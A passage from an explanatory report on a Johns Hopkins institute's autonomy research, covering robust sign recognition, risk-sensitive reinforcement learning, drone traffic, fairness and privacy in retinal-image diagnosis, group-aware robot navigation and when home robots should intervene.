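The compositional network did far better under attack, but it misread 38% of signs even without an attack, which is too many for use in a car. Extra training on details reduced the errors made without an attack but did not improve accuracy under attack.

Cosgrove and colleagues also combined an ordinary network with a compositional one, using the compositional one only when the ordinary one had low confidence in its answer. They report that this gave the best balance between accuracy and resistance to attack. But if a patch makes the ordinary network give a wrong answer with high confidence, the compositional network is never used.

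The attacks were the best available in 2020 and did not use knowledge of the network's inner workings. The researchers added the patches to digital images, not to real signs. The results are good evidence that recognising parts helps, but they do not show that the defence would stop newer attacks or an attacker who had studied it.

### Learning from the worst outcomes

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, which can hide rare disasters. Suppose one way of driving a robot always earns 10 points, while another earns 12 points nine times out of ten and loses 5 points the tenth time. The second averages 10.3, so an ordinary system chooses it. If the worst tenth of outcomes counts double, the second method's weighted average falls to 8.9, and the system chooses the first instead.

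Raman Arora and Ryan Gardner led the institute's project on this subject and wrote *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (2022) with Jared Markowitz and two others. Their method ranks complete attempts at a task from worst to best and gives each a weight based on its rank, which determines how much the attempt influences what the system learns. Designers can choose weights that imitate how people treat gains and losses, but the researchers got their best results from moderately pessimistic weights, which emphasise the attempts that went badly.

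The researchers tested the method in six simulated environments where robots move among randomly placed obstacles. Pessimistic weights reduced the penalties that the robots incurred for accidents and increased the total reward, because the system kept practising what it did badly. When the researchers set a limit on the penalties, the method earned more reward within that limit than methods that weighted all outcomes equally.

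The method can learn only from failures during training, so it offers little protection against dangers that don't appear there. The project also had broader aims than this paper covers. Johns Hopkins APL mentioned surgical robots and vehicles moving among people, which are much harder tests than a simulated obstacle course. The research has continued elsewhere, and *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites the paper. APL also lists risk-sensitive reinforcement learning among its current research.

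### Drone traffic and explanations

Lanier Watkins of APL and Louis Whitcomb of the engineering school led a project on managing drones that fly below 400 feet. The team planned to simulate traffic, test methods for planning flights and avoiding obstacles, and identify rogue aircraft. Watkins argued in an interview with DroneLife (2023) that the Federal Aviation Administration's plan relied too heavily on human control and could not scale to 65,000 flights an hour.

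Watkins and five colleagues presented their approach at an engineering conference in June 2021. Watkins told Johns Hopkins APL that real drones may depart from their flight plans or receive false GPS positions, and that the model would have to account for this. A traffic system matters most in these cases, so a simulation that left them out would be a poor test of safety. NASA has a similar programme, described in *Uncrewed Aerial System Traffic Management Beyond Visual Line of Sight*, but it works with the aviation regulator and drone companies to make flights beyond the operator's sight routine, which gives it a more direct route from simulation to use.

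Mark Dredze and Anna Buczak led the project on explaining the decisions of deep-learning systems. They planned to explore three methods: finding which inputs caused a decision, producing rules that describe the system's behaviour, and selecting short texts that justify its predictions. Johns Hopkins APL described these aims in 2021 but gave no results. For assurance, an explanation has to match how the system reached its decision, because a text that merely sounds convincing could make people trust a system that is wrong.

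It is also unclear what engineering results have come from the institute's later Challenge Grants.

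## What has it done on fairness, social behaviour and public policy?

The other three of the first ten projects dealt with rules for driverless cars, fairness and privacy in medical AI, and robots that move among people. The papers on privacy and on robots name the institute as their funder. It probably also supported the driverless-car survey and the fairness papers.

### Rules for driverless cars

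Tak Igusa of the engineering school, Joshua Mueller of APL, and Johnathon Ehsani and Jeff Michael of the school of public health led the project on driverless cars. They planned to simulate traffic and policies in a Baltimore community and to survey public opinion, according to Johns Hopkins APL. Together, these would estimate how a policy affects traffic and whether people would accept it.

Suppose a fleet of driverless cars can make 600 ordinary trips a day, and a city reserves a fifth of all trips for people who cannot drive. If those passengers need help getting to the car and their trips take twice as long, the fleet can make only 500 trips, 100 of them reserved. A simulation could estimate how much longer everyone would wait, and a survey could show whether residents would accept the longer wait.

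All four leaders were among the researchers who surveyed 2,265 American adults in May and June 2022. *Advancing Transportation Equity and Safety Through Autonomous Vehicles* (Ehsani, Michael and colleagues, 2024) reports that 26.4% at first supported fully self-driving cars in their community. Respondents then read that such cars could offer free or very cheap rides to people who have trouble getting around. Support rose to 49.7% if the cars widely served older people, 50.5% for people on low incomes, and 54.3% for people with impaired vision.

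The increase is large, but some of it may come from the wording. Everyone read the same favourable statement, which mentioned no drawbacks, and no comparison group answered the questions without it. If a city tried the policy, opponents would point out its drawbacks. In a later UC San Diego survey, *Americans Don't Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash*, about 85% of Americans expected driverless cars to cost drivers their jobs. More than 46% thought the cars would widen the income gap, and only about 6% thought they would narrow it. Opinions may also change with experience, and Batur and Pendyala found in early 2026 that only about one in fourteen American adults had ridden in a driverless car.

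Ehsani and colleagues proposed that state and city regulators make companies reserve a share of trips for the people who most need them. They also wanted companies to test the cars in underserved neighbourhoods. They wrote that few places had a rule on reserved trips, citing *State Laws for Autonomous Vehicle Safety, Equity, and Insurance*, a review by Ehsani, Hellinger and colleagues (2022). The survey paper does not report that any government had adopted the proposals. Although it gives regulators a reason to consider reserved trips, it does not estimate their cost because it contains no results from the Baltimore simulation.

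### Generated images for under-represented patients

More than 34 million Americans have diabetes, which can damage the retina. That is too many for ophthalmologists to examine regularly, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *New AI Approach in Retinal Diagnostics Targets Inclusivity for Patients*. Software could screen them, but it may be less accurate for groups that rarely appear in its training images.

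Philippe Burlina of APL and Yinzhi Cao of the engineering school led the institute's project on this problem. Burlina's team studied an extreme case, in which the training images included healthy and diseased eyes from white patients but only healthy eyes from black patients. A system trained on these images could learn to treat signs of dark skin as signs of health.

The team generated the missing images. They used a generative model, which learns from real images to produce realistic new ones, each corresponding to a list of numbers. The researchers trained a second program to estimate the probability of disease from these numbers. They took a generated image of a black patient's healthy eye and changed its numbers in small steps, each in the direction that most increased that probability. Signs of disease appeared, while most other features stayed the same. The researchers added enough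 of these images to balance the training set and trained a new diagnostic system on it.

*Addressing Artificial Intelligence Bias in Retinal Disease Diagnostics* (Burlina, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) used generated images to address bias in diagnosing diabetic eye disease. *AI Fairness via Domain Adaption Application to AMD Detection* (Joshi and Burlina, 2021) did the same for macular degeneration, which damages central vision. *TARA* (Paul, Hadzic and colleagues, 2020) added a program trained to predict a patient's skin colour from the diagnostic system's internal data. The diagnostic system is penalised during training when skin colour is easy to predict, so it learns to rely less on it.

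Cao and Burlina also worked on skin diseases, including the Lyme disease rash. *EdgeMixup* (Yuan, Hadzic and colleagues, 2022) made skin tone less prominent by blending each photograph with an outline of the rash, without generating synthetic patients.

The table shows accuracy before and after each change. Some of the figures follow from the published averages and gaps.

| Study | White or light-skinned patients | Black or dark-skinned patients |
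|---|---|---|
| Burlina and colleagues, diabetic eye disease | 73.0% → 77.5% | 60.5% → 70.0% |
| Joshi and Burlina, macular degeneration | 80.5% → 85.7% | 63.0% → 79.9% |
| Paul and colleagues, diabetic eye disease | 77.0% → 79.0% | 66.5% → 78.5% |
| Yuan and colleagues, skin disease | 86.2% → 83.6% | 73.1% → 81.5% |

In the eye studies, accuracy improved for both groups, so making the system fairer did not reduce overall accuracy. In the skin study, overall accuracy fell from 85.1% to 83.4% because diagnoses were slightly less accurate for light-skinned patients. That test included only 26 images of dark skin, so the improvement for dark-skinned patients amounts to about two more correct diagnoses.

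A further test makes the eye results less reassuring. Joshi and Burlina tried their system on about 614 other images, all from black patients with macular degeneration. It detected 54% of the cases, up from 43%, but still missed almost half. One possible reason is that the program learned what the disease looks like entirely from white patients. If the disease looks different in a darker retina, the generated images will not show the difference.

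Real images may be more useful than generated ones. Paul and colleagues tested their method on photographs of celebrities, using a system that classified people as young or old but had been trained without any older women. Their full method cut the gap in accuracy between men and women from 21.7 percentage points to 11.8. A simpler method, which used some real photographs of older women to set a separate decision threshold for each sex, cut the gap to 0.7 points, but it did worse than theirs on the eye images.

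Other researchers have since had some success with generated images. *Augmenting a prognostic deep learning system for referable diabetic retinopathy and maculopathy* (2025) reports that such images improved predictions of who would develop diabetic eye disease within two years. But their advantage over reusing real images of diseased eyes was not statistically significant.

Someone also has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap. Paul and colleagues proposed a score that is a weighted average of the reduction in the gap and the change in overall accuracy, with chosen weights. With equal weights, Yuan and colleagues' method scores 4.7, because it reduced the gap by 11.0 points and accuracy by 1.7.

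They also tested a method that masked skin tone in the images. It reduced the gap by 12.3 points and accuracy by 11.3, which gives a score of 0.5. Accuracy for dark-skinned patients stayed at 73.1%, so the gap narrowed only because light-skinned patients got worse diagnoses, yet the positive score suggests an improvement. Paul and colleagues wanted ethicists and policymakers to help set the weights, but better weights would not fix this flaw, so anyone using the score should also check that the worse-off group has gained.

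### Generated images and privacy

Someone with access to a diagnostic system may be able to work out whether a particular person's image was in its training data, which could reveal that the person was a patient at a certain hospital. In *Defending Medical Image Diagnostics against Privacy Attacks using Generative Methods* (2021), Paul, Cao and colleagues proposed that hospitals give outside developers generated images instead of real ones. Their method discards any generated image that is closer to a real image than the two most similar real images are to each other.

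The researchers tested this on images of diabetic eye disease. A system trained on 10,000 real images was right 73.2% of the time, and a typical attack correctly guessed whether an image was in the training data 64.3% of the time. When the system was trained only on generated images, the attack succeeded 49.8% of the time, no better than chance, but diagnostic accuracy fell to 68.8%. A training technique that makes systems memorise less brought accuracy back to 73.3% without helping the attacker. The same technique reached 75.5% with real images, so using generated images still lowered accuracy by about two points.

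The method measures similarity pixel by pixel, so it could treat two photographs of the same eye in different light as if they came from different people. Paul and colleagues also did not compare it with differential privacy, an established method that adds random noise during training and offers a mathematical guarantee of privacy.

Protecting privacy could also reduce fairness. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that generative models tend to leave out some of the variety in their training images. Patients from small groups may be the first to be left out. The paper does not break down accuracy by race, so it cannot show whether this happened.

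### Robots that respect groups

Chien-Ming Huang of the engineering school and I-Jeng Wang of APL led the project on robots that move among people. Many robots treat pedestrians as separate obstacles, so they may cut between two friends who are talking. In one commercial area, up to 70% of people walked in groups.

In *Learning a Group-Aware Policy for Robot Navigation* (2020), Katyal, Gao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a simulated robot to move more politely around people. The robot earns 0.1 points for every metre it gets closer to its goal and one point for arriving. It loses points when its centre comes within 0.8 metres of a person's, and the penalty grows as it gets closer, reaching 0.05 points per step at 0.7 metres. Anything under 0.6 metres counts as a collision, and the robot loses 0.25 points.

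To protect groups, the researchers drew a boundary around people walking together. The robot loses 0.25 points for every step it spends inside the boundary or within 0.6 metres of it. Crossing an eight-metre space earns about 1.8 points, so two steps through a group would take away more than a quarter of the reward. The robot therefore learns to go around, which reduces the reward much less because the robot still ends up the same distance closer to its goal.

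The researchers ran 250 simulated trips in each of four settings, with five or ten pedestrians. Over all 1,000 trips, their robot cut through groups 86 times, compared with 728 for an earlier method that considered only individuals. Collisions fell from 56 to 40, but the trips took 7% to 17% longer.

The robot clearly learned what the researchers rewarded. Whether people would like it is less certain, because the simulated pedestrians followed a formula and the researchers based their measure of discomfort on distance. Collisions on 4% of trips would also be far too many in a hospital.

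The team then tried the system on Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, which walked about six metres among a few people at reduced speed. A motion-capture system tracked everyone's position, so the demonstration did not test whether the robot could detect people with its own sensors. Katyal and colleagues noted that a robot cannot always go around a group, for instance in a narrow corridor.

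### When should a machine intervene?

Huang and Ariel Greenberg used one of the institute's later Challenge Grants to address the problem of robots that keep out of people's way but fail to help when needed. Their team was studying what artificial agents would need to act with "prosocial intent", according to a February 2025 post by the institute. This included designing ethical policies for intervention and getting machines to recognise situations they can't handle. The posts announce the research but not its findings.

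Preventing harm can mean overriding a person's choice. A home robot might see an elderly man climb onto a chair to change a light bulb. Blocking him might prevent a broken hip, but he may understand the risk and prefer to take it. Always deferring to him would allow some preventable injuries, while always intervening would take away his control over his own home.

The case for a robot intervening is strongest when the harm is serious and the person has not noticed it, or when someone else is in danger. It is weaker when the only person at risk has chosen to take that risk. A robot may have difficulty telling these situations apart, and even an accurate one could raise many false alarms. If ten of 10,000 situations are dangerous, a robot that recognises nine of them and wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of the others will produce about 100 false alarms and nine correct ones.

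If the robot used force every time, it would needlessly override people about 100 times to prevent nine accidents. A spoken warning is much easier to justify, because a false alarm would annoy people only briefly. Owners could also set limits in advance, such as allowing the robot to call for help after a fall but never to restrain anyone. This would fit LaPointe and colleagues' demand that people be able to override a machine.

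### Public policy and public comment

The article by LaPointe and colleagues, the institute's leaders, also contains the closest thing to an institutional position on policy. They argued that policy should turn social norms and a community's priorities into requirements for autonomous systems. This general principle does not commit the institute to supporting any particular law.

More recently the institute has organised policy discussions. In early 2025 it and the university's Berman Institute of Bioethics hosted a meeting of the Ethical & Responsible AI University Collaborative, where specialists in AI, ethics and the humanities discussed how universities could guide the development of AI. The two institutes also ran joint seminars that spring. Jon Penney of Osgoode Hall Law School spoke about what AI regulators could learn from privacy law, and Tom Zick of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center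 spoke about benchmarks for responsible AI.

These events give the institute access to lawyers and ethicists who do not work for a defence laboratory, which is useful given its ties to APL. The speakers express their own views, and being invited does not give them a say in what the institute funds.

The same applies to the institute leaders' comments to the press. In February 2025 Dahbura spoke to The National Desk, an American news programme, about whether the United States should work with China on safe AI. He described the competition as "an arms race of sorts", the institute reported. That July, after the White House published its AI action plan, he told the same programme that emerging uses of AI needed safety guardrails. The two views are compatible, but a government that believes it is in a race may be reluctant to accept guardrails that slow it down.

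Bellingham commented in September 2025 on the US Coast Guard's report about Titan, the submersible lost with five people on board in 2023. He argued that oversight and engineering standards could have averted the disaster. "If something catastrophic happens, it should be because it wasn't preventable," he said.
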